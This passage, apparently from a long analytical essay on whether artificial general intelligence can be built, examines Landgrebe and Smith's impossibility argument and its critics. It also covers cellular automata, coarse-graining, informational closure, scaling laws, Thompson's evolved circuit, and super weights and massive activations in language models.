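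Fodor and Pylyshyn could answer that the places for lover and beloved are the symbolic structure they had asked for. But Smolensky's method also allows roles to overlap, so the contents of one partly mix with those of another. The network then behaves almost, but not exactly, as the symbolic rules predict. He compared the symbolic level to Newtonian mechanics and the network level to quantum mechanics.

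The comparison also helps Smolensky's opponents, because engineers build bridges with Newton's laws and ignore quantum mechanics. An approximation is good enough if its errors stay small. If a concept-level copy gets each step of thinking right 99% of the time and never notices a mistake, it will complete a chain of 100 steps correctly only about 37% of the time. It may do far better if it can check its results and go back to fix mistakes. Nobody can tell from argument alone which case applies to human thinking.

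The two sides also give builders different advice. Fodor and Pylyshyn would build systems of symbols and treat networks as one possible way of running them. Smolensky would build networks that learn their own connection strengths, though in 1988 he thought it "far from clear" that such networks had enough computational power for high-level tasks. Fodor and Pylyshyn complained that people who ran networks to see what they would do had very little idea what the networks were good for. Loosemore thought this kind of exploration was unavoidable with complex systems.

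Hofstadter and Smolensky thus give a reason to copy the mind at a finer level than whole concepts, but not at the level of cells. Loosemore's concept-like units are already near that level, so these arguments count against the tidy design but not his human-like one.

### Landgrebe and Smith's argument

Landgrebe and Smith compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine, which the laws of physics rule out. They think mathematics rules out AGI, along with machines that have the general abilities of a crow. Their argument, slightly condensed, runs as follows:

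1. AGI requires technology at least as intelligent as a human being.
2. The only way to engineer such technology is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software.
3. To emulate a system in software, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can build a model of this kind for a complex system.
5. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.
6. Therefore nobody can emulate it, and AGI is impossible.

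Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with "logic systems", whose behaviour people can predict from physics and logic. *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence* (2021) gives examples of logic systems that include motor vehicles, the solar system and trained neural networks. In their book, they list seven properties of complex systems.

| Property | What it means | Example |
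|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary character | The system gains and loses elements and ways of behaving | A child learns to swim |
| Element-dependent interactions | The result depends on what kinds of element meet | Different proteins do different jobs in a cell |
| Force overlay | Several basic physical forces act together | Gravity and electromagnetism in a living body |
| Non-ergodic behaviour | Averages over possible states do not predict what happens over time | Children's games in a playground |
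| Drivenness | Outside energy keeps the system from settling down | An animal that feeds |
| Context-dependence | Surroundings change the elements and how they interact | A housefly grows erratic behind a window pane |
| Chaos | Small initial differences can become large | The weather |

This list overlaps with Loosemore's four features. Development corresponds to evolutionary character, and identity is a stricter form of element-dependent interaction. But Loosemore's features belong to the parts of a system, so a designer can look for them in a plan, whereas most of the seven features on this list describe the system as a whole.

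Non-ergodicity matters most to Landgrebe and Smith's case against machine learning. Suppose that half the people in an office always drink tea and half always drink coffee. On any one day, half the cups will contain tea, but over a year any one person will drink only tea or only coffee. The average over people is a poor guide to any individual. Landgrebe and Smith argue that living systems produce behaviour with no stable distribution, so no sample of it can be representative, and a network trained on past conversations will sooner or later fail badly in a new one.

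The office is non-ergodic but still easy to predict, because anyone who watches for one day knows what each person will drink for the rest of the year. So non-ergodicity alone does not put a system beyond mathematics. Neither does chaos. The equations for several bodies pulling on one another can be chaotic, but space agencies still land probes on asteroids. The case for premise 4 has to rest on all seven properties together, and on the record of failed attempts to model systems that have them.

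### Brain emulation and the second edition

Landgrebe and Smith also reject copying the brain in full detail. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2024) quotes them as saying that explaining a single memory would require identifying the cells and molecules that produce it and what each one does. They add that such explanations must cover individual people rather than people in general, and that even an approximate model would depart from reality exponentially fast.

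David Chalmers suggested that engineers might let intelligence evolve inside a computer. Landgrebe and Smith answer that evolution is more complex than the intelligence it produced, so emulating evolution would be harder than emulating intelligence directly. Their answer assumes that an artificial process would have to reproduce natural evolution. The objection would not apply to a search that produced intelligence by a simpler route.

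According to Landgrebe and Smith's publisher, the second edition, dated 2025, keeps the core argument. Landgrebe and Smith list several changes, including a new chapter on the limits of physics, a discussion of the difference between knowing how to do things and knowing facts, and a case that the original argument covers large language models. When critics raised ChatGPT, Landgrebe and Smith replied that it is a logic system, in effect a very long equation with billions of parameters. They called it narrow AI because, they said, it can respond only to prompts related to its training material.

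They support this by counting possible conversations. If each remark allows 1,000 sensible replies, there are 10^12 possible conversations after four replies, too many for any training set to include. But a learner doesn't need to see every case. There are about 8 × 10^39 ways to choose two twenty-digit numbers to add, and a child learns to add any of them from a modest number of examples. The count matters only if conversation has no patterns that carry over from one case to another.

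Landgrebe and Smith wrote in their book that it was impossible to even begin collecting enough data to train a network to respond appropriately to any conversation as a whole. Rapaport doubts that ChatGPT understands anything, but he remarks that it arguably does respond this way. Current language models also solve problems that are not in their training data, so "narrow" no longer describes them well. Landgrebe and Smith can still deny that these systems understand, feel or want anything, but that would not show a limit on what the systems can do.

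### A missing proof

William Rapaport, a computer scientist at the same university as Smith, divides premise 4 into a weaker claim, that nobody currently has the mathematics to model complex systems fully, and a stronger one, that no such mathematics can exist. The conclusion needs the stronger claim, but Rapaport thinks the book supports only the weaker one.

The halting problem shows what a proof of impossibility looks like. Suppose some program could always tell whether any other program will eventually stop. Someone could then write a second program that runs the first on the second's own code and does the opposite of what it predicts, looping forever if the prediction is "stops" and stopping if it is "loops". The prediction is wrong either way, so no program, including any written in the future, can always predict this correctly. Landgrebe and Smith instead survey known methods, explain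 why each falls short, and cite the opinions of physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Rapaport compares this to arguing that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough.

Rapaport also doubts that AGI requires such a good model. Landgrebe and Smith fault machines for missing puns and for responding badly in emergencies, but people do both. They want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, which no human driver is. Every model leaves something out, and Rapaport argues that a mind has to leave things out to act in time.

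Landgrebe and Smith replied that they had never demanded perfection. They said that people cannot model a complex system at any level of exactness, even the level that lets a foraging parrot master a new situation. This avoids the charge of perfectionism but makes premise 4 harder to believe, because scientists do have partial models of animal learning, memory and perception. Their book defines a model as "adequate" if its errors do not matter for the purpose at hand. For someone building general intelligence, the errors that matter are those that would make the machine less capable, not those that would make it different from a particular person.

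### One hurricane and hurricanes in general

The philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023) develops this distinction in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*. He points out that nobody can predict to the minute when a hurricane now at sea will make landfall, yet scientists can build models that behave as hurricanes generally do. Similarly, it may be impossible to build a copy of someone that will make every choice that person would make. That would be a problem for people who hope to live on as software, but a builder of AGI needs only a system of the general type, one with human-level intelligence.

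Gliders in the Game of Life are a smaller example of the same thing. Predicting where and when a glider will appear in a large random pattern usually requires running the pattern, but anyone can make a glider with five cells.

Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, also considers an argument from how well people cope with a complex world. No computer model can predict whether it will rain on a given street at 3 p.m. a month from now. People can't predict this either, so they pack both sun cream and an umbrella. People do not cope if coping means handling the world as well as someone with an adequate model of it would, and if it only means getting by with rules of thumb, a computer may be able to do it too. Landgrebe and Smith replied that they had not made the argument in this form, and agreed that it is flawed.

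Simon then asks whether software itself can have the seven properties. He thinks the Game of Life arguably has them, judged by what happens inside the simulation, and so do neural networks during training. Their parameters change, they get stuck in local solutions, and tiny differences can lead to different results. Landgrebe and Smith reply that a logic system can mimic some of a complex system's output without being a complex system.

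The two sides use "complex" differently. The Game of Life is complex in Loosemore's sense, although a computer can run it perfectly. Landgrebe and Smith reserve the word for systems that no computer model can capture. There is good evidence that the brain is complex in Loosemore's sense, but if premise 5 uses Landgrebe and Smith's sense, it assumes much of what they set out to prove. In their reply, they also concede more than they may intend, because a machine whose output matched human performance across the full range of cognitive work would have general intelligence in the ordinary sense, whatever kind of system it was.

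### From "cannot be modelled" to "cannot be built"

Premises 2 and 3 extend the argument from a limit on models to a limit on machines by assuming that an engineer has to be able to predict how a mind behaves before building one. People have often built things first and modelled them later. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot's theory of heat engines. Landgrebe and Smith count a steam engine as a logic system only with respect to its main function, and say it is a complex system when one takes into account the energy lost in its boiler. They have also acknowledged, in answer to other critics, that no mathematical model covers how tyres slow a car, and that engineers may rely on tests instead.

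Their 2021 paper does consider trial and error. It says that if a device made this way works, a mathematical model of it exists or someone can construct one, and that a trained neural network is itself an algorithm. This is true of networks, but training produces that algorithm, and the builders don't have it when they start. So the need for a model does not prevent anyone from building a machine that nobody could have designed in advance. If a trained network ever matched human intelligence, its parameters would be the model that premise 3 requires, at least of intelligence as a general type.

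Loosemore accepts much of the first half of their argument, but he concludes that builders should experiment rather than give up. His method requires a way to recognise success but not a theory that predicts it. Premise 2 is fairly close to his view, since he also wants to copy human cognition, though he considers this the safest route rather than the only one.

Landgrebe and Smith's worry about changing conditions still applies to any builder who relies on tests. If a machine passes 1,000 tests in a row, its builder can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 0.3% of the time, as long as the tests are a random sample of the situations it will be used in. If those situations change, the builder can no longer rely on that figure.

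## Whether large-scale behaviour can be predicted from local rules

Loosemore thought nobody could work out a complex system's overall behaviour from the rules of its parts, and Landgrebe and Smith think nobody can model such a system adequately. Physicists and computer scientists have tested similar claims on systems much simpler than a brain, whose rules they know completely. Some questions about the large-scale behaviour of these systems have no general method of solution, but others have an exact and very simple one.

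### Rule 110 and computational irreducibility

The simplest of these systems are the elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of cells, black or white, and at every step a cell's new colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can be coloured in eight ways, and a rule must choose black or white for each, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules, which Wolfram numbered from 0 to 255. Rule 110 works like this:

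- A white cell turns black if its right-hand neighbour is black.
- A black cell turns white if both its neighbours are black.
- Every other cell keeps its colour.

Under Rule 110, small patterns travel across a regular background and collide, and their collisions can carry out any computation that a computer can. The rule is therefore universal, like the Game of Life. In principle, someone could translate any program into a starting row and let the rule run it.

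This means that no general method can answer some questions about long-run behaviour, for the same reason as in Life. A method that could tell, for every starting row, whether a certain pattern will ever appear would also solve the halting problem, because one can translate any program into a row that produces the pattern exactly when the program halts. *On Principles of Emergent Organization* (2023) gives the same result for all universal cellular automata. Particular rows can still be easy to predict, such as an all-white row, which stays white forever.

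A process is computationally irreducible if nobody can find its state after a million steps with much less work than going through all of them. Rule 150, by contrast, is reducible. At each step, a cell becomes black if an odd number of three cells (itself and its two neighbours) are black. After two steps, a cell is black if an odd number of itself and the cells two places away on either side were black at the start. For four steps the distance is four places, and so on for every power of two. A million is the sum of seven powers of two, so seven jumps, each covering one of those powers, can replace the million steps.

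Nobody has found jumps like this for Rule 110, and there is good evidence that none exist for some other automata. *Majority-Vote Cellular Automata, Ising Dynamics, and P-Completeness* shows that predicting automata whose cells vote with their neighbours is as hard as evaluating an arbitrary circuit of "and" and "or" gates. If many parallel processors could make these predictions in time that grew only with the logarithm of the number of steps, they could speed up every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in reasonable time. Most computer scientists doubt that this is possible.

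### Averages that no general method can calculate

An engineer seldom needs to know the state of every cell, but averages can be just as hard to predict, as Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues (2008) proved in *More Really is Different*. They studied the Ising model, a grid of "spins" that can each be 0 or 1. Physicists invented it to describe magnets, and researchers have since applied it to neural activity, protein folding and flocking. Each arrangement of the spins has an energy, which depends on the individual spins and on pairs of neighbours. Gu and colleagues studied the ground state, the arrangement with the lowest energy.

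A ground state can carry out logic. Take three spins, a, b and c, whose energy is ab − 2ac − 2bc + 3c.

| a | b | Energy if c = 0 | Energy if c = 1 | Value of c in the ground state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The three spins act as an "and" gate because, if an outside magnetic field holds a and b at chosen values, c is 1 in the ground state only when a and b are both 1.

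Only adjacent spins interact on a square grid, so Gu and colleagues needed larger blocks to apply the same principle. They designed blocks that apply an automaton's rule, copy a value or swap two values, and repeated the same arrangement of blocks across an infinite grid. A magnetic field along one edge sets the automaton's starting row. In the ground state, each successive row of blocks contains the automaton's state one step later. If the automaton is universal, no general method can work out the ground state from the interactions between spins.

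To extend this to averages, they replaced the copying blocks with "magnifiers", large blocks whose spins are all 1 when the block copies a live cell and all 0 when it copies a dead one. If the magnifiers are large enough, they dominate the grid's magnetisation (the share of its spins that are 1), which then reflects how many of the automaton's cells are alive over its whole history. That number can depend on the result of a program, because one result may release patterns that grow without limit and another may not. So there can be no general method for calculating the magnetisation from the interactions. Other magnifiers give the same result for correlations between spins a fixed distance apart, and for the number of arrangements that share the lowest energy.

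One objection is that real systems are finite, whereas a cellular automaton needs infinitely many cells to be undecidable, as *Self-referential basis of undecidable dynamics* (2017) points out. Checking every arrangement of a finite grid would reveal its ground state. Gu and colleagues reply that infinite systems are essential to understanding real ones. For example, phase transitions such as freezing strictly exist only in infinite systems, but physicists need the concept.

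This is a good defence of infinite models, but it doesn't make any finite system undecidable. A brain has a limited number of cells and a limited life, so some computation would answer any well-defined question about what it will do, though that computation might be hopelessly long. A grid of 300 spins has 2^300 arrangements, or about 2 × 10^90. Loosemore pointed an AGI mailing list to the proof, but said he did not need a result that strong, because he claimed only that emergent properties can be practically impossible to work with.

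The proof also doesn't show that minds are among the hard cases. Gu and colleagues chose interactions that make the grid behave like a computer, and they acknowledge that physicists can solve many repeating Ising systems.

### When a simpler rule gives the same answer

In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), Israeli and Goldenfeld argued that builders can do more than run a computationally irreducible system and watch it, unless they want to predict every detail. They reported the work more fully in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006).

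Their method is coarse-graining, which replaces a detailed description with a simpler one. They divide the row into groups of N cells and turn each group into a single cell, using some fixed function P. They then look for a rule B for these larger cells that keeps in step with the detailed rule A. The coarse-graining is exact if, for every starting row x,

P(A^N(x)) = B(P(x)).

The left side applies the detailed rule for N steps (A^N) and then groups the cells, while the right side groups the cells first and then applies the simple rule once. The two results must always match exactly. Israeli and Goldenfeld also required P to discard some information, and excluded groupings that turn everything into the same colour.

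One of their examples starts from Rule 146, the "spread" rule in Wolfram's trained arrays, which produces a random-looking pattern when every cell follows it. The cells are grouped in threes, and a group counts as black only if all three cells are black. The simpler rule for the groups is Rule 128, under which a cell is black only if it and both its neighbours were black, so solid black areas shrink from their edges until they vanish.

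```
           Rule 146, cell by cell     Rule 128, group by group
start      #.# ### ### ### .#.        .   #   #   #   .
step 1      .. ### ### ##. ..
step 2       # .## ### #.# .
step 3         ..# ### ...                .   #   .
```

Hashes are black cells, dots are white cells, and blanks are cells that depend on others outside the diagram. After three steps of Rule 146, only the middle group is entirely black, as one step of Rule 128 predicts.

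This always works. A group's colours after three steps depend on nine starting cells, its own three and the three in each neighbouring group. If all nine are black, Rule 146 leaves at least the middle seven black after one step, the middle five after two and the middle three after three, so the whole group is black.

We still have to show that the group cannot become black in any other way. Under Rule 146, a cell is black only if the three cells above it were black-black-black, black-white-white or white-white-black. If three adjacent cells are black, then every three consecutive cells among the five above them must have one of these patterns.

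- If the first three of the five were black-white-white, the fourth must have been black, or the middle cell below would be white. But then the last three began white-black, which never gives a black cell.
- If the first three were white-white-black, the middle three began white-black, which fails for the same reason.
- If the first three were all black, the fourth must have been black too, and then the fifth.

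Three black cells in a row therefore always come from five black cells in a row one step earlier. Applying this to each overlapping set of three shows that five come from seven, and seven from nine. So a group is black after three steps exactly when it and both its neighbours were black at the start, which means the groups follow Rule 128.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found exact coarse-grainings for 240 of the 256 elementary rules. The 16 they could not simplify are Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, and their variants with left and right swapped, black and white swapped, or both. They suspected that they had failed only for lack of computing power. There are already 65,534 ways to assign a colour to every possible group of four cells, excluding the two that give every group the same colour. *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata* (Song and Grochow, 2020) introduced a search that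 abandons an assignment as soon as part of it fails. The search covered groups of up to seven cells, for which there are about 3.4 × 10^38 possible assignments. It found 56 more cases in which one elementary rule simplifies to another, though none needed groups of seven.

### Shortcuts to what matters

A simplification can be exact without being useful. In a random starting row, one in eight groups of three cells is entirely black, and after one step of Rule 128 only one in 512 is. So Rule 128 correctly predicts that large black areas will disappear, but it gives almost no information about the random-looking texture in the rest of the row.

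Rule 110 is a more serious case, because it is the only elementary rule that Israeli and Goldenfeld knew to be universal. They could reduce it to Rule 0, which turns every cell white, but only by treating the sequence white-black-white-black-white as black and all other groups of five as white. Rule 110 never produces that sequence, so the reduction predicts only that the sequence will not appear. They also found versions of Rule 110 that keep most of the detail. For groups of twelve cells, for example, merging reduced the 4,096 possible states by 1,131. They had more success with Albert and Culik's universal automaton, which has 14 colours. By choosing suitable values for the rule-table entries that Albert and Culik had left open, they found a simple coarse-graining that follows three kinds of lasting structure and ignores more complicated details.

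Rule 184, a model of single-lane traffic, shows how useful a coarse-graining can be. Black cells are cars, and a car moves one place to the right if the next place is empty. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the road into pairs of places and recorded only whether each pair held zero, one or two cars. Over two steps, exactly one car crosses from one pair to the next if the first pair has a car and the next isn't full, and otherwise none does, regardless of which place in a pair a car occupies. The simplified version loses the positions of individual cars but still shows empty road, flowing traffic and jams.

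So even if nobody can predict every detail of a system, what matters about it may be easy to predict. In Rule 146, changing a few cells can alter the detailed pattern across the whole row and for all time, but it doesn't affect the groups if their colours stay the same. This counts against arguing directly from the brain's complexity that thought cannot be modelled. It also weakens Loosemore's argument, since someone who wants to simulate traffic jams can program the rule for pairs without discovering the rule for cars.

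Israeli and Goldenfeld also give some reason to expect coarse-grainings to be common. By grouping cells in pairs, they could simplify about a third of the elementary rules to other elementary rules. They also tried random rules with four colours, the same as the number of states a pair can have, and only about one attempt in 16 million succeeded. They attribute the difference to regularities in the table of rules for pairs, which is large but follows entirely from the eight entries of the original rule. They conjecture that almost every cellular automaton can be simplified on a large enough scale, although part of their evidence concerns trivial simplifications like the one from Rule 110 to Rule 0.

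The success rate for automata is weak evidence about the chances of success with a brain. Israeli and Goldenfeld knew each detailed rule and could test thousands of groupings against it, but nobody has a complete rule for the brain. A brain's cells also differ from one another, so there is much less reason to expect the regularities that come from repeating one short rule everywhere. The useful groups in a brain need not consist of neighbouring cells, whereas the groups in these experiments do.

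### Levels that can be predicted from themselves

Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, proposed a more general test. They compare a self-contained level of a complex system to software. When a computer runs the command c = a + b, the value of c depends on a and b, and not on what individual electrons do in the transistors. They define three ways in which a large-scale level can be closed, meaning self-contained:

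- Informational closure: the level's own past predicts its future as well as the complete past of the parts does.
- Causal closure: every difference among the parts that affects the level's future also shows up at that level, so someone can control the level without attending to finer details.
- Computational closure: the simplest machine that reproduces the level's behaviour is a coarse-graining of the simplest machine that reproduces the behaviour of the parts.

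In symbols, if X stands for the parts and Z for the large-scale level, informational closure requires

I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z).

I is mutual information, which measures how much you learn about one thing by knowing another. The equation requires only that knowing about the parts would not improve the prediction, so the future can still be uncertain.

Rosas and colleagues proved that informational and causal closure imply each other. For levels that depend only on the present state of the parts, they also proved that these two imply computational closure, though the reverse does not hold. This bears directly on what Loosemore called the global-local disconnect, because if a level has computational closure, someone with a theory of the parts can simplify that theory into a theory of the whole.

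A container of gas with two chambers illustrates the first test. At each step, one molecule, chosen at random, moves to the other chamber. If seven of ten molecules are on the left, there is a 70% chance that six will be there after the next step and a 30% chance that eight will. Knowing which seven they are doesn't change these odds, so the number of molecules on the left is a closed level. The number of live cells in the Game of Life is not a closed level, because predicting it requires knowing where the cells are. Three live cells in a line become another line of three, but three that are far apart all die.

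Their closest example to a mind is a Hopfield network, a simple model of memory. Each neuron is on or off, and the strengths of the connections between neurons store several patterns, or memories. The network's state resembles each memory to some degree. If a memory covers 100 neurons and 80 of them match it, the overlap is (80 − 20)/100 = 0.6. The input to every neuron depends only on these overlaps, so all states with the same overlaps have the same probabilities for what happens next. Someone could predict how the network will recall a memory by following a handful of overlaps instead of thousands of neurons.

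Suppose one of the memories is Anna's face. Recognising her would be a process with its own laws, and a machine that followed those laws could leave out the neurons without losing anything about the recognition. The same would be true of human cognition as a whole if a description of a person's thoughts, feelings and memories, at some level, predicted what that person will think next as well as a complete record of the brain would. Cognitive-level emulation could then work without copying cells, and that level would have the scale separation that brain emulation researchers are looking for.

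The test also makes precise the worry that a copy might leave out a hidden mechanism. If an overlooked process affects someone's next thought, and nothing at the chosen level already reflects its effect, measuring that process as well will improve predictions. In effect, Smolensky uses the cup of coffee to argue that whole concepts fail the test because finer features influence what people think of next, but the subconceptual level might still pass.

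But a closed level isn't always simple. Israeli and Goldenfeld's 63-colour version of Rule 110 is closed but almost as complicated as the original. Someone copying a mind could safely leave out the detail below a closed level. However, an engineer working from purposes couldn't tell from closure alone which mechanisms to build at that level, so it could still contain mechanisms whose role nobody understands.

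Nobody has shown that human cognition has these kinds of closure. Rosas and colleagues worked with mathematical models, and they acknowledge that the theory is difficult to apply to measurements of large systems because the machines they would have to estimate can be huge. If researchers can observe only some of the parts, as in any study of a living brain, the method gives only a best guess about causes. The theory also assumes that the system's statistics stay the same over time. Learning violates that assumption, and learning is where Loosemore expected complexity to cause the most trouble. *Emergence* (2025), a review covering several sciences, also questions how closure relates to the idea that emergence brings something new.

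### Scaling laws

Rosas and colleagues mention deep learning as a striking case in which knowing every part does not reveal what happens at a larger scale. The people who train a neural network know the rule for each unit and can read every parameter, but they cannot derive the network's abilities from this knowledge. They can still predict some of its large-scale behaviour, because they have measured how that behaviour changes with the size of the network.

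The usual measure of a language model's predictions is loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the word that comes next. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that tracking how fast loss falls is key to understanding how AI advances. He says that modern AI mostly harnesses the results of training a predictor on a great deal of data, a process he calls simpler and less interpretable than designing each ability.

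In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues published measurements showing that loss falls as a power law in computing power, data and the number of parameters, according to the podcast CoRecursive. This means each tenfold increase reduces the loss by the same fraction. If the exponent is 0.05, for instance, ten times the computing power reduces the loss by about 11%. These scaling laws let developers train small models and estimate the loss of a much larger one before training it.

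Researchers found these laws by fitting curves to the results of many training runs, not by deriving them from the rules for the units. In 2023, Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed one of the theories of why the curves have this shape, and a toy example shows the idea. Suppose predicting text requires many separate facts. The most common is needed half the time, the next a sixth of the time, the next a twelfth, and the kth a fraction 1/(k(k + 1)) of the time. A model that has learned only the n most common facts will lack the necessary fact a fraction 1/(n + 1) of the time. With 9 facts it fails one time in ten, and with 99 one time in a hundred.

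This is a power law, and it follows from how often each fact comes up, whatever units the model is made of. If real scaling laws arise in a similar way, they are an encouraging example of large-scale behaviour that doesn't depend on most small-scale details. But the explanation takes the frequencies as given, assumes that the network learns the facts in order, and doesn't explain how the network represents them.

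A measured regularity can also change without warning. OpenAI published the losses of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, fitted two straight lines to these losses. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If the losses are natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it. Under a power law, steady growth in computing power should have made the yearly falls gradually smaller.

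The scaling laws relate loss to resources, whereas METR's two lines are plotted against dates, so the change does not refute the laws. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong forum post, gw (2026) argues that publicly known events explain most of the jump. On this account, OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its initial training. It then solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used computing power that had meanwhile become available. gw does not claim to know that this is right. Either way, nobody could have predicted the change of pace from the 2022–2025 trend alone, because the trend did not include the causes of the change.

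Low loss is useful to developers only if it goes with ability. Kaplan (2026), now Anthropic's chief science officer, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after its initial training. But developers then train models further with reinforcement learning, which the original model's loss does not reflect. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, measured how much the later stages matter in reasoning models with public parameters. Among models with the same initial perplexity, scores on an index of general capability rose about 52% as fast over time (uncertainty range 35% to 75%) as the best scores among all reasoning models with public parameters.

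By Rosas and colleagues' standard, loss alone is therefore not a closed level for predicting ability. Two models can predict text equally well after initial training and end up with quite different abilities, so forecasting a model's abilities also requires knowing how its developers trained it afterwards.

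## Whether intelligent systems depend on parts nobody can explain

Developers can forecast a language model's loss without knowing what any of its parts do. Loosemore's case for copying the mind, however, is about a system's parts, and he expected some to be indispensable and opaque. Researchers can look for such parts by ablation, which means disabling a part to see what goes wrong, and then try to work out what it did. If disabling the part makes the system fail, that system needed it, but a different system might do the same job without it.

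### An evolved circuit

Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used artificial evolution to design an electronic circuit that tells two tones apart. The tones repeated 1,000 and 10,000 times a second, and the circuit had to hold its output at 5 volts for one and at zero for the other. The experiment used a corner of 10 by 10 cells on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose cells a computer can rewire by changing bits in the chip's memory. Many people thought the task couldn't be done. A clock would have made it trivial, but the circuit had none, and each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, roughly 100,000 times faster than the tones repeat.

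Each design took 1,800 bits to describe, so there were 2^1800 possible designs, a number with 542 digits. The program began with 50 random designs. It loaded each one onto the real chip, played it ten half-second tones, each at one of two frequencies, and scored it by how much its average output voltage differed between the two. The best design passed unchanged into the next generation, and the program made the other 49 by recombining and mutating good designs.

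No design in the first generation could do the task, and the best one put out a constant 5 volts. The designs had clearly improved after 650 generations. After 3,500, the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope, and by about 4,100 the last stray spikes had gone. This took roughly 200,000 trials at five seconds each, or about twelve days. Earlier attempts had failed because they scored only whether the voltage was above or below a threshold. Evolution, like gradient descent, needs a score that rewards partly correct designs.

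Thompson then held the outputs of cells constant to find which ones the circuit did not need. Only 32 of the 100 cells mattered. Some of these had no chain of wires through which they could affect the output. Holding most of these unconnected cells constant caused small faults, such as unwanted pulses, but doing so to one of them badly damaged performance, although no other cell used its output. He suggested that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

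The circuit also depended on the particular piece of silicon. When he loaded the best design onto another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, and it took another 100 generations of evolution to make it perfect again. The circuit worked over the 10°C range in which it had evolved, but a 60-watt bulb near the chip made it unreliable.

He and a colleague later explained part of this. They found that whenever the input goes high, every feedback loop in the circuit stops changing, most of them within 20 nanoseconds. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the input going low again, the output correctly reflects how long the input was high. Something must be keeping time while the circuit is inactive. They ruled out most explanations and guessed that a tiny stray capacitance slowly charges or discharges, but they could not confirm it.

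They understood the rest much better. When the input goes low, one section of the circuit starts to oscillate in a way that depends on how long the input was high. Two other sections turn the oscillation into a steady output, which requires precise delays along the connecting wires. The unconnected cells all lie on or next to those wires, and changing the delays in a simulation had much the same effect as disabling the cells. The cells therefore fine-tune the delays.

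Copying a system at a higher level can leave out physical details that it depends on, as happened with this circuit. The researchers simulated its logic with many different delays and also rebuilt it from separate chips, but neither copy could tell the tones apart. Both reproduced the arrangement of logic gates without the physical effect that kept time. Evolution could have used the physics of neurons just as this program used the physics of silicon, so a copy of human concepts and their interactions might fail in the same way.

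But only this circuit needs the unexplained timekeeper. An engineer who can use a clock can build an ordinary, easily understood circuit that tells two tones apart. Even without knowing how this circuit keeps time, the researchers could conclude that it is very unlikely to drift into new behaviour after months of use, because its loops return to the same fixed state every time the input goes high.

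### Four activations and one weight

Training has produced equally odd parts in language models. A model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. A series of layers then updates these numbers. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that a few activations are enormous. In LLaMA2-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, or weights, the largest is around 2,000, while a typical one is around 0.2. Out of some 40,000 activations after a given layer, at most four are this extreme. They always occur at the same two places in the list, and only for the first token and the first full stop or line break.

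The model depends on these four activations, even though they look like errors. Setting them to zero in one early layer ruined its predictions, while setting four ordinary activations to zero had no effect. Replacing the original four with their average values did no harm, so they carry no information about the text. Sun, Chen and colleagues compare them to bias terms, which are constants that a network adds whatever its input.

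*The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that a model can depend just as heavily on a single weight. Llama-7B, an earlier model of the same size, produced gibberish after one weight was removed. Removing 7,000 other large weights, some of them larger, made little difference. The table gives each model's perplexity on Wikipedia text and its average accuracy on a set of tests, but the two models were given different sets.

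| Model | Change | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | None | 5.47 | 69.0% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Four massive activations set to zero | Infinite | 36.8% |
| LLaMA2-7B | The same four set to their averages | 5.47 | 68.9% |
| Llama-7B | None | 5.67 | 70.1% |
| Llama-7B | One super weight removed | 1,211 | 35.1% |
| Llama-7B | 7,000 other large weights removed | 6.08 | 69.2% |

The two discoveries are connected because the super weight, which is in an early layer, helps to create a massive activation. Removing the weight shrinks that activation by 75%. When Yu and colleagues removed the weight but restored the activation, the model recovered about 42% of the accuracy it had lost, so the weight must also do something else. Removing it makes the model much more likely to predict common words and punctuation, which is a clue to its other role. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the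 intact model gives "cold" a probability of 81%. Without the weight, its top choice is "the", at 9%.

In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the ablation on five models, and all of them collapsed. In OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024. Ablation did nothing in five other models, so they report that the effect is not universal. But in those models they removed the largest weights, and Yu and colleagues had already found that the critical weight need not be the largest, so the models may have had super weights that were not removed.

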